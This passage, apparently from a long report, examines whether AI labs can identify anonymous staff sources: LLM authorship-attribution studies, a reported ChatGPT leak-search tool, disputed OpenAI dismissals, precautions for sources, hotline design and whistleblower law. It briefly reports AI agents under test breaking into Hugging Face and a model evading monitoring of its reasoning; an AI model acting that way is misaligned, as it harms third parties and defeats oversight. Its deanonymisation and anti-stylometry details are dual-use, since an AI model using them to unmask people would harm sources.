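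The profile that the system extracts can include notes on writing style, but the system relies mostly on what people say. It is therefore a greater threat to an employee who has complained about the lab under a pseudonym for two years than to one who sends a single careful message.

### Comparing a text with named suspects

A lab that already has a list of suspects can compare their writing with the submission instead of searching the internet. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, tested a task closer to this, using news articles. Their software measures features such as average sentence length, punctuation, the number of function words and the share of words that appear only once. A language model adds a description of tone and style, then uses all of this to judge whether two texts have the same author.

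In the simplest test, the system had to decide which articles came from one suspected journalist, who had written half of them. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.674 when it had ten earlier articles by the suspect to learn from and 0.827 when it had 500. Most of the improvement came from the first 300. Guessing would score about 0.5. A model that compared the articles without the measurements scored only 0.681 with the same 500 samples.

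The score fell to 0.595 with three suspects and to 0.363 with ten. When the system had no suspects and had to find the author in a large database of journalists, its first guess was right 7.8% of the time. Even when its shortlist included the right author, that figure was only 12.5%.

These results suggest that style alone would be a poor way to pick one person out of a dozen. But Zhang and Zhang used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and professional journalists write in fairly similar styles. Newer models have done far better with some writers.

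### Models that already know the writer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked who had written them. Claude named her, while ChatGPT guessed Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other prolific writers. Piper reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. She got the same result for the column on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's API, so her account details probably didn't give her away.

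A political column narrows the field of likely authors considerably, but a school progress report doesn't. When one user tested Claude on writing by friends who had published little under their own names, it failed to identify them.

Others repeated the experiment with varying success. *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers of Semafor got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book, though the model may have seen the book in training. The columnist Megan McArdle used an unpublished science fiction novel, and Claude needed 1,132 words to identify the author, FlowingData reported. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, found that Claude could recognise even a little-known blogger.

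After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the follow-up post *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that the model often refused the task and never named the same blogger. One reader found that it could still tell who wrote 500 words of a forthcoming post, but not who wrote another piece that Opus 4.7 had identified. A refusal or wrong guess from one model therefore gives a source little protection, because an investigator can try another.

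These were individual trials, and people are more likely to write about a startling success than a failure. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on thousands of texts. Each model received one text at a time, with no web access, writing samples or list of names. The largest collection was 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviewers' names had never been published, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

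Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Some reviewers had chosen not to appear on that list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

The result is particularly relevant to AI labs because ICML reviewers are machine-learning researchers, as many lab staff are. But a peer review contains the writer's technical opinions and often mentions papers the writer knows well. In a separate set of public reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. An account of a skipped safety test would usually contain fewer such clues.

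Desai and colleagues tested how much a paper's topic alone reveals about who wrote it. For each of 34 new research papers, they gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked which two researchers worked on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It succeeded 53% of the time with the title and abstract, and 76% of the time when it tried to name an author from the full text. The full text adds content as well as style, so the last increase can't be attributed to style alone.

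The model's familiarity with the writer mattered most. Fable 5.2 rated its familiarity with each ICML reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified none of the reviews by people whose names it rated 0 and 76% of those by people whose names it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the account behind 2% of comments by users who had not posted in the forum during the previous year, and 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts. Longer texts also helped. The model identified the writers of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

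A researcher with many papers and a blog could therefore be recognisable to anyone with a good model and a long enough sample of her unsigned writing. A launch coordinator who has published nothing is much safer from outsiders, but the lab has plenty of the coordinator's writing to compare with an unsigned sample.

### What a lab can compare

An employer investigating a leak may have years of a suspect's emails, chat messages, design documents and performance reviews to search. *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that speaking habits can also survive in automatic transcripts of meetings. Writing samples are especially useful with weaker models. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) found that open-source models did badly with only a list of authors' names. They did better when they also had examples of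 each author's writing, but still not well enough to be reliable.

An AI lab has another advantage over most employers because it builds the models. It could presumably run one without the safeguards that make public versions refuse to identify an author, or train one on its own staff's messages.

The samples may still be a poor match for the unsigned text, because people write differently in a chat with colleagues than in a letter to a stranger. Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, found that a standard method identified 82% of authors from a pool of 40 when it compared samples of their existing formal writing. In a second group, people wrote a new essay of about 580 words on a set topic, without trying to disguise their style. The method identified only 37% of them, although there were only ten candidates. The groups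 were different and the second was small, but the gap suggests that writing a new kind of text can make an author somewhat harder to identify, even when they make no effort to hide.

Business writing may be even harder to attribute. The best method that Miralles-González and colleagues tested identified up to 89% of authors in a collection of amateur fiction but only about 24% in a collection of corporate emails. The comparison is rough because the emails contained errors and the number of suspects varied.

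Several features of a leak also work against the investigator:

- **Length.** An article may quote only a sentence or two from the source. Twenty words contain too few function words to measure.
- **Technical language.** In a list of test results, the subject dictates most of the words. There is less personal style to find, although the results may reveal what the writer worked on.
- **Editing.** A reporter may tidy a quotation, and a group that writes an open letter may rework each other's sentences until no single style remains.
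- **AI drafting.** Desai and colleagues' models named the authors of only 1–4% of public reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-written. If staff also draft their everyday messages with AI, the lab's samples will be less useful too.

An internal report gives the lab its best chance of identifying the writer by style. It is the researcher's own unedited prose and might run to 800 words. If she also emailed her manager to protest about the same skipped test, the lab can compare the report with a sample on the same subject, written to the same kind of reader.

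### False matches

The system is less reliable than its F1 score of 0.827 for one suspect suggests, because the suspect wrote half of the articles in that test. If its precision and recall were both 0.827, it would recognise 83% of the suspect's articles and wrongly attribute about 17% of other people's articles to the suspect.

Suppose the lab uses such a system on one unsigned message and checks its twelve suspects one at a time. The real source has an 83% chance of matching. Each of the eleven innocent people has a 17% chance, so on average about two of them will also match. A person who matches therefore has only about a 30% chance of being the source (0.83/(0.83 + 1.9)). The lab could accept only the closest match, but Zhang and Zhang's score with ten suspects was just 0.363.

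Colleagues are also harder to tell apart than strangers. When Piper tested messages that a friend had written in a private chat group, Claude wrongly named Piper and another member of the group. It also attributed a different person's writing to yet another friend. Piper thinks this happens because people pick up habits from those around them. A team that has worked together for three years probably shares phrases, abbreviations and ways of structuring an argument, so a match might show only that the source belongs to the team.

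Piper's friends had little public writing, while some of the people Claude named instead had a public presence. A lab could make the same mistake. If the source is the unpublished launch coordinator and another suspect writes a popular blog, a model may name the blogger because it was trained on the blogger's writing but not the coordinator's. Giving the model equal amounts of writing from all twelve suspects would reduce this bias.

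Some models' reported confidence helps indicate when their answers are uncertain. On the public texts in Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported the highest average confidence of the models tested but was the least accurate, so an investigator can't trust every model's confidence equally. These figures also don't measure how often Fable 5.2 would be wrong when choosing among twelve colleagues with similar jobs.

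The reasons a model gives for naming an author are less helpful than they seem. ChatGPT told Piper that her college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy. Desai and colleagues had a model check factual claims in several other models' explanations, and external evidence supported about 96% of the claims it assessed. But a true statement about a suspect isn't necessarily why the model chose that name. A fluent explanation could still persuade a manager who already suspected the person.

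Someone could also imitate a colleague on purpose. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, giving it only a username and a forum. For 74 of the 166 users who were very familiar to the model and whom it had identified from their real comments, it later attributed at least one of two imitations to the user being imitated.

Judges in American federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, as Mikros explains. An error rate measured on news articles or Reddit posts would reveal little about how accurate the method is for a particular team. To get a meaningful error rate, a lab would need to test its method on messages it knows were written by the same twelve people and that are about as long as the unsigned text.

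### Rewriting as a defence

The researcher can try to change her style before she sends anything. The table compares several ways of doing so.

| Test | How the text changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhang, one suspect (F1 score) | AI paraphrase | 0.827 | 0.762 |
| Zhang and Zhang, one suspect (F1 score) | AI rewrite guided by the features that exposed the author | 0.827 | 0.561 |
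| Desai and colleagues, private peer reviews | AI rewrite to hide style | about 41% identified | about 15% |
| Desai and colleagues, Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | AI rewrite to hide style | 17% identified | 10% |
| Wang and colleagues, ten candidates | Author imitates a novelist | 37% identified | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues, ten candidates | Author writes differently by hand | 37% identified | 14% |

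An ordinary paraphrase does little to hide the author because it often keeps the original sentence structure and phrasing. Zhang and Zhang's guided version runs the identification system on the text to find which features identify the author, then tells a model to change them. This brought the score close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Khan and colleagues also profiled each author's writing habits before rewriting, and cut F1 scores by 60–70% on blogs and reviews.

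A person can get a similar effect without software. When Wang and colleagues asked people to hide their identity by changing how they wrote, the identification method did only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten candidates. The groups were small (17 to 27 people), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The test also used older methods, not the newest models.

Rewriting a text with AI hides the writer's identity less well when their work is familiar to the model. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 out of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and still attributed 27 or 28 correctly after an AI rewrite.

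One reason is that a rewrite is supposed to keep the meaning, and the meaning contains clues. Suppose the researcher's draft reads, "They waived the bio test two days after the date moved, and nobody in the channel objected." A model might turn this into, "Two days after the launch date changed, the team skipped the biological-weapons test, and no one in the chat complained." The second sentence has a different rhythm and almost none of the same phrasing, but it still reveals that the writer knew when the date changed and could read the chat channel, which leaves the same dozen suspects. She would have to remove the remark about the channel to protect herself better.

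Guided rewriting can also remove some content. Zhang and Zhang's instructions allow the model to replace specialist terms and shift an article's emphasis, which may explain part of the method's success. Zhang and Zhang checked that the overall meaning stayed similar, but a disclosure may need to be more exact, since changing "waived" to "postponed" would change the researcher's accusation.

The rewriting tool creates another risk. An online service receives the draft in its original style, often with an account name and internet address, and may keep all three. For this reason, Wang and colleagues warn people at high risk not to use online translation. If the researcher pastes her draft into the lab's own chatbot, she may give her employer both the disclosure and proof of who wrote it.

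The finished text could lead the lab to that record. In another test by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Human text that a model has rewritten may be harder to trace, but a lab that recognised its own model's style in an anonymous report would have a reason to search its chat records for the draft.

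A source who uses an AI service without an account in her name may still be identifiable. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied services that pass a user's prompts to an AI company without identifying the user. They compared the anonymous conversations with earlier ones from known users. They could correctly link at least one anonymous conversation to its author for 50–75% of the roughly 30 known users of coding assistants, but for at most about 10% of general chatbot users. Their method allowed wrong matches for up to 10% of people who were not among the known users. Rewriting the prompts first made almost no difference.

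If the researcher rewrites her draft with a model that runs entirely on her own computer, she doesn't have to send it to anyone. She would still have to delete the original draft and any saved conversation, and check that the new version says what she meant.

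## How have AI companies searched for leakers, and what is known of the results?

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff use a special version of ChatGPT to look for people who talk to the press. The report relied on one unnamed source. AI companies seldom describe their leak investigations, so most of what outsiders know comes from such reports and from employees who dispute their dismissals.

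### OpenAI's search tool

The search starts when a news article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how it works:

1. Security staff give the text of the article to the custom ChatGPT, which has access to internal documents and to employees' emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.
2. The software looks for files and chat channels that contain the published information.
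3. It shows who had access to them and suggests possible sources.

Palazzolo mentions in the original report, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, that the tool also compares articles with access logs. In the invented case, this would cut the list from the 60 people with permission to open the schedule to the 12 who opened it.

A keyword search could do part of the same job. If an article reported that the lab had "waived" a test, searching for that word would turn up the schedule but miss a chat message such as "no bio evals on this one", which a language model could recognise as the same fact. OpenAI has a great deal of text to search. Former employees told Palazzolo, in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used Slack to discuss work. Remarks that people at other companies might make aloud are often written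 down there.

The tool can't find a conversation that nobody wrote down, and if forty channels discussed the same fact, its list might include half the company. Its biggest effect may be to save time. A security team might not spend two days tracing a minor story by hand, but it could run every story through the software in minutes.

Nobody has reported that OpenAI identified a source this way. The Decoder said it was unclear whether the tool had caught anyone. The person who told The Information about the tool also disclosed internal information, and nobody has publicly named that person either.

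How well such a search works depends on how widely a company shares information. OpenAI used to share it very widely, according to five people quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). It kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on Slack and GitHub. The five worried that this made spying easier, but it also made sources harder to identify, because many people could have seen the same material. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work, and in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. As fewer people can open each file, the tool's lists should get shorter.

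### The October 2026 dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, examine its internal records of the incident. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

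On 1 September, The Information published an article about security concerns over a technique behind Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. Safety researchers worried that people would no longer be able to check such a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. TNW (2026) had reported at Astra's launch that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when the model tried to evade oversight. The day after The Information's article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, complained of "confused reporting".

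About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. The three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. In a statement that day, OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

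On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. They denied that they were the source of the Astra article and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Each also posted an account of what OpenAI had told them:

- **Korbak** said the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
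- **Balesni** said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any and called the dismissals "pretextual", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
- **Wang** said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they never did.

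OpenAI replied on 9 October that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote.

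OpenAI has not publicly specified what the three people it dismissed did. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests some of the alleged violations involved that work. METR declined to comment to NPR.

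These dismissals are disputed, and none is a proven case of a company unmasking an anonymous source. Korbak and Balesni dealt with outside researchers under their own names, with OpenAI's knowledge. The complaint Wang describes is about opening an inbox, not sharing its contents. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of them of being the source of the Astra article, and nobody has publicly identified that source.

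OpenAI hasn't explained how its investigators reached their findings, and the news reports on the dismissals don't mention the ChatGPT search tool. OpenAI's own records could probably settle part of the dispute, since a mail server can log when each account opens an inbox, and the IT department may still have Wang's request to remove her access. OpenAI may be withholding the details because it doesn't discuss personnel matters, or because they would look weak in public. As of early December 2026, neither side is publicly known to have produced evidence that would settle the dispute.

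### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI and Meta

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information was involved (*OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). The firings followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK.

In a podcast interview that June, discussed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, Aschenbrenner said that a company lawyer questioned him, and that OpenAI then searched his messages and documents and found the alleged leak there. He described it as a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He had earlier warned the company that foreign spies could get into its systems. An OpenAI spokesperson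 told the New York Times that his dismissal had nothing to do with that warning, according to Digital Trends.

Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, seems to have relied on his own judgement of what was confidential. According to the 2026 letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI evidently disagreed with Aschenbrenner's judgement and may have disagreed with Balesni's. An employee who shares such materials under her own name has no anonymity to protect her if the company later takes a stricter view.

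If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI started with a person and searched his records until it found a leak, rather than starting with a published article and tracing its source. Such a search can produce grounds for dismissal even if the company never learns what it set out to find. Suppose one employee in five has broken some rule about information, and a full search of their messages would reveal it. If the lab in the invented case searched the records of all twelve suspects, the chance of finding at least one rule-breaker would be 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%. The lab could then dismiss that person for a real violation without learning who sent the schedule to the reporter.

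Meta dismissed far more people. In February 2025, it told The Verge, another technology news site, that after an investigation it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It did not name them, explain how it had found them or say whether any worked on AI. The dismissals show that a large technology company can find people it believes are leakers, but not how many leakers it missed or how many of those dismissed had tried to hide.

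| Case | Alleged conduct | How the company identified the person | Did the person try to stay anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Sharing a document with three outside researchers | By his account, a search of his messages and documents | Apparently not |
| Izmailov, OpenAI, 2024 | Leaking, with no public details | Unknown | Unknown |
| About 20 employees, Meta, 2025 | Sharing confidential information | Unknown | Unknown |
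| Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | By their accounts, how they dealt with outside safety groups | Unknown, but OpenAI knew of their contact with outside researchers | Not in those dealings |
| Wang, OpenAI, 2026 | By her account, accessing an executive's email | Unknown | No sign that she did |

There seems to be no comparable public case of an employee at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or xAI losing a job as a suspected press source. These companies may have had fewer leaks or investigated them less, or the people they dismissed may have kept quiet, perhaps because a settlement forbade both sides to discuss the departure.

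### What the companies are protecting

AI companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. A competitor that learns how a lab trained its model can save months of work. American law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignores leaks may also weaken its position in court. In a 2024 indictment, the US Department of Justice accused a Google engineer named Ding of copying AI trade secrets to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies.

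The best-documented identification of an employee at OpenAI also comes from a security case. On 30 September 2026, the company found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

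ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarises the evidence in the criminal complaint. The room had no camera when someone installed the recorder, but other cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room about six times in September. He had no authority to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to trace the device's origin and identify the employee who planted it, but hasn't described how.

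The complaint also relies on questions he allegedly typed into workplace software about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. AsiaOne reports that he also used an AI tool for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An investigator can often tell what someone wanted from their questions to an AI assistant, instead of having to guess from an ordinary log of opened files.

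Alfozan is accused of bugging a room, not of talking to a reporter, and the case provides no evidence of how well anonymous submission tools work. But it does give a lab grounds to defend close monitoring of its staff. OpenAI's spokesperson told AsiaOne that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and has to guard against insiders as well as foreign states.

The security argument is weaker for OpenAI's search tool, which starts from a news article. Spies and competitors normally keep what they steal to themselves, so the tool is mainly useful for finding people who talk to journalists. Some of these people disclose trade secrets, and a company may fairly want to know who revealed its training methods. But the tool works just as well on an article about a skipped safety test, which may contain nothing of value to a competitor.

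### How often has anonymity held?

AIWI, the non-profit behind Third Opinion, has collected 22 cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, six of them named and 16 anonymous. These counts can't be used to work out how often anonymity held.

Many insiders choose to speak publicly, as the three former OpenAI employees did in their letter, so a name in the collection doesn't show that anonymity failed. A case counts as a failure only if the employer identified someone who tried to stay anonymous. If all six named people chose to come forward, the collection contains no publicly known failures.

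The 16 anonymous cases are just as hard to interpret. "Anonymous" may mean only that the public doesn't know the person's name. A reporter may know it, and the employer may have identified the person and arranged a quiet departure.

The larger difficulty is the cases that nobody collected. Suppose that 100 employees of AI labs passed on information while trying to stay anonymous. Here are two invented histories:

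| | Employers identify few sources | Employers identify most sources |
|---|---|---|
| Identified, and the case becomes public | 6 | 6 |
| Identified, and the person leaves quietly | 0 | 54 |
| Never identified, and the case becomes public | 16 | 16 |
| Never identified, and the case stays unknown | 78 | 24 |
| Share of sources identified | 6% | 60% |

The public cases would include six named people and 16 anonymous ones in both histories, even though the true risk to a source would be ten times as high in one as in the other.

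The collection is also too small to rule out an identification risk of about one in six, even under generous assumptions. Suppose the 16 anonymous insiders were a random sample of all sources who had tried to stay anonymous, and someone had confirmed that no employer had identified any of them. If the real chance of identification were 17%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all 16 would remain unidentified (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

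To measure how often employers identify sources, someone would have to follow a group of sources from their first contact with a recipient and find out years later which ones had been identified. Newsrooms have some idea how many people contacted them but often never learn what happened inside the company. A company knows whom it has identified, or thinks it has, but not how many sources it missed. Combining what they know would mean telling somebody who the sources were.

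## What can lower the risk, and what does anonymity cost a source?

Since nobody knows how often labs identify sources among their staff, the researcher in the invented case can't look up how well a precaution has worked. She can still consider which ways of identifying her it blocks and which it leaves open. Some precautions are up to her, and others depend on the reporter, the lab or the law.

### What a source can do

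For sensitive disclosures, SecureDrop suggests that a source buy a new computer and USB stick with cash, and run Tails from the stick. A computer she uses for nothing else has no monitoring software from her employer, and no bookmarks or synchronised history that could appear on her other devices. Tails helps if someone later searches the computer. SecureDrop also tells sources not to use a phone or tablet. In a café, she should sit with her back to a wall so that cameras can't film her screen or keyboard. Before submitting, she should check that the .onion address on the newspaper's landing page matches the one in SecureDrop's directory, since a different address could lead to a fake site.

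If a source mainly fears her employer, her first priority is to keep every search, draft and message off the lab's laptops and network, because the lab can search those laptops and its network logs without asking anyone. Paying cash and using an unfamiliar café matter less to her, since they protect against someone who can demand records from a bank or an internet provider, usually through a court. If she brings her own phone to the café, the phone company may have a record that she was there.

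The hardest advice to follow is to leave the evidence alone. The researcher first opened the schedule for work, as eleven colleagues did. If she reopens, prints or copies it, she creates a log entry that they may not have. Writing down what she remembers at home would add nothing to the logs, but it would give the reporter only a stranger's recollection.

Even if she does all this perfectly and also disguises her writing style, the lab still has its list of the twelve people who opened the schedule. If the head of the launch team had told only her and one colleague about the waiver, the list would have two names. If he had told only her, he would know who had talked as soon as he read the article, whatever laptop or network she had used.

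She could wait until more people know about the waiver, though the model might launch first. She is also safer if other people talk to the same reporter. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. The story relied on eight people familiar with the testing, according to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases. Eight accounts are more convincing than one, and the reporter doesn't have to rely on any one person for a given detail.

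### What a recipient can do

The reporter decides what the lab gets to see and when. Each of the usual precautions costs something in evidence, speed or public value.

| Measure | What it hides | What it leaves exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the document instead of publishing it | Printer dots, spacing, cropping and other marks | The facts, and the list of people who knew them | Readers can't see the evidence |
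| Leave out details that few people knew | Clues that would shorten the list | The central fact | The story is vaguer and easier to deny |
| Wait before calling the lab or publishing | The close match in time between the source's activity and the story | The document's access log | The launch may go ahead first |
| Check facts without showing the lab the original | Everything the lab could learn from a copy | Whatever the questions give away | The lab can answer evasively |
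| Tell few people in the newsroom | The name, from colleagues who might let it slip | The reporter's own records | Fewer people can catch a mistake |

Describing a document also hides how much of it the newsroom has. If the Washington Post had only described its document, the FBI could not have matched the missing bullet point to the screenshot that Perez-Lugones allegedly printed. But readers would have had to trust the newspaper's summary. A description also still exposes a source if the employer planted a false fact in her copy.

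A reporter who waits before calling the lab makes it harder for the lab to match events by time. Suppose the researcher visited the newspaper's website from work once, and each of her eleven fellow suspects has a 5% chance of visiting it from work on any working day. If the reporter calls the next day and the lab checks only the day before, it will find on average about 0.6 innocent visitors. If the reporter waits two working weeks, the lab has to check ten days, and on average about 4.4 of the eleven will have visited at least once (11 × (1 − 0.95^10)). Waiting doesn't change the list of people who opened the schedule.

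To confirm the story, the reporter could ask the lab which safety tests it completed before the launch, without mentioning the schedule or the word "waived". The lab then gets no copy to examine for clues like the creases on Winner's pages. But the lab's press office may reply that the company follows its testing policy, and the reporter must then reveal more or publish with less certainty. Fairness also limits how vague the reporter can be, because the lab can't properly answer an accusation it hasn't heard.

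Showing the document to an outside expert avoids the press office but adds another person who could talk, as Winner's case also showed. Finding a second source, if there is one, is safer. An editor may reasonably insist on knowing who the source is before publishing a serious accusation. The rest of the newsroom seldom needs the name, though a colleague who knows the company might notice an identifying detail that the reporter missed.

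### What an employer can change

Some labs use outside companies to run their hotlines. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports of violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. The reports go to the executive responsible for that policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. OpenAI's hotline has an Integrity Line web address, so it apparently uses the same EQS product as the European Commission. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that the company has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify an anonymous source.

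An outside operator can withhold its own records from the employer, but it can't control what the employer's network records. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, investigated a hospital whose firewall logs included connections to its whistleblowing app. The hospital could therefore have traced staff who used the app, according to the European Data Protection Board. It appears to be Perugia Hospital, which the Garante fined €40,000 even though the system contained no reports at the time, according to DataGuidance's *Italy* (2022). Global Law Experts describes a similar case at an airport company, where the app also lacked encryption. The company and its software supplier had to pay more than €60,000 in total.

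Even if OpenAI's promise is accurate about the hotline, the company's network may record the site's name when an employee opens it at work. The policy also links to "go/integrity", a kind of short address that usually works only inside a company and passes through the company's own server, which could log who clicked. A lab could avoid these records by leaving the hotline's address out of its logs and telling staff to type the public address into a personal device.

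The people who receive reports should also be separate from those who can search the logs. OpenAI's policy directs safety concerns to its Compliance team. But staff can report misconduct, which under the policy includes media leaks, to the company's security investigators, who may also lead the inquiry. OpenAI's security staff reportedly also use ChatGPT to search for press sources. An employee who reports misconduct to the investigators may therefore be talking to close colleagues of the people who look for leakers.

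A lab could require someone outside the inquiry to approve each search of the access logs, and keep a record of it. Investigators would still need the schedule's edit history to find out who dropped the test, because it shows who typed "waived". The list of people who read the schedule is much more useful for finding out who reported the dropped test than who dropped it. Requiring approval would slow the inquiry, and a lab would probably want an exception for a suspected theft of model weights.

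Keeping logs for less time limits what anyone can search later. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) describes a €50,000 fine in Italy, half of it for keeping web browsing logs too long and €20,000 for unlawfully processing email metadata. The Garante held that Italian limits on monitoring workers apply if an employer could use metadata to monitor them, even if it doesn't routinely do so. An AI lab still has a good argument for keeping some logs longer, since it may not discover a spy for months.

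### Which rules forbid an employer to look?

Japan has the most direct ban on trying to identify whistleblowers. Under an amendment scheduled to take effect on 1 December 2026, an employer must not "demand without justifiable grounds the identity of a whistleblower" or do anything else to identify one, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004). Baker McKenzie's *Japan 2026 guidelines update for Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) adds that companies should tell staff what they do to prevent such attempts.

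The ban can cover attempts to identify a source who went to the press. Abe, Johns and Fukazawa (2025) explain in *Key Upcoming Changes to Japan’s Whistleblower Protection Act* that some reports to the media or non-profits qualify for protection. The source needs reasonable grounds to believe that wrongdoing has occurred or is about to occur, and a reason for going outside the organization, such as a well-founded fear that her employer would reveal her identity.

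The ban has gaps. The Act doesn't define "justifiable grounds", and a lab would probably argue that tracing a leaked trade secret qualifies. A hotline officer who reveals a source's identity faces a fine of up to 300,000 yen, but the Act sets no penalty for an employer that tries to identify the source. The Act also covers only reports of crimes and certain other breaches of listed laws, so it might not protect someone who reports that a lab skipped a voluntary test.

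British regulators have punished an attempt to unmask an anonymous writer, even without a general ban on unmasking. In 2018, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and a second regulator fined James Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The letter claimed to come from a shareholder, and some of its allegations concerned Staley. According to the FCA's final notice (2018), he told the bank's security team to look for the author. He did not try to identify the author of a second letter because it claimed to come from an employee and so might fall under the bank's whistleblowing policy.

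The regulators objected that Staley had a conflict of interest and had not obtained clear confirmation from the bank's experts that he could try to identify the anonymous author. They didn't decide whether a bank may ever do so, but they required Barclays to report to them each year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. AI regulators could copy this requirement. It would be easier to draft than a ban because nobody would have to define in advance which searches are justified, but it would work only if companies reported honestly.

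Neither California's SB 53 nor the general terms of OpenAI's policy explicitly ban trying to identify an anonymous source. In an appendix for EU staff, OpenAI promises not to disclose a source's identity beyond authorised personnel without her consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that this consent requirement appears only in the EU appendix. Even there, the promise covers only disclosure and does not bar OpenAI from trying to find out who the source is.

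### What anonymity costs

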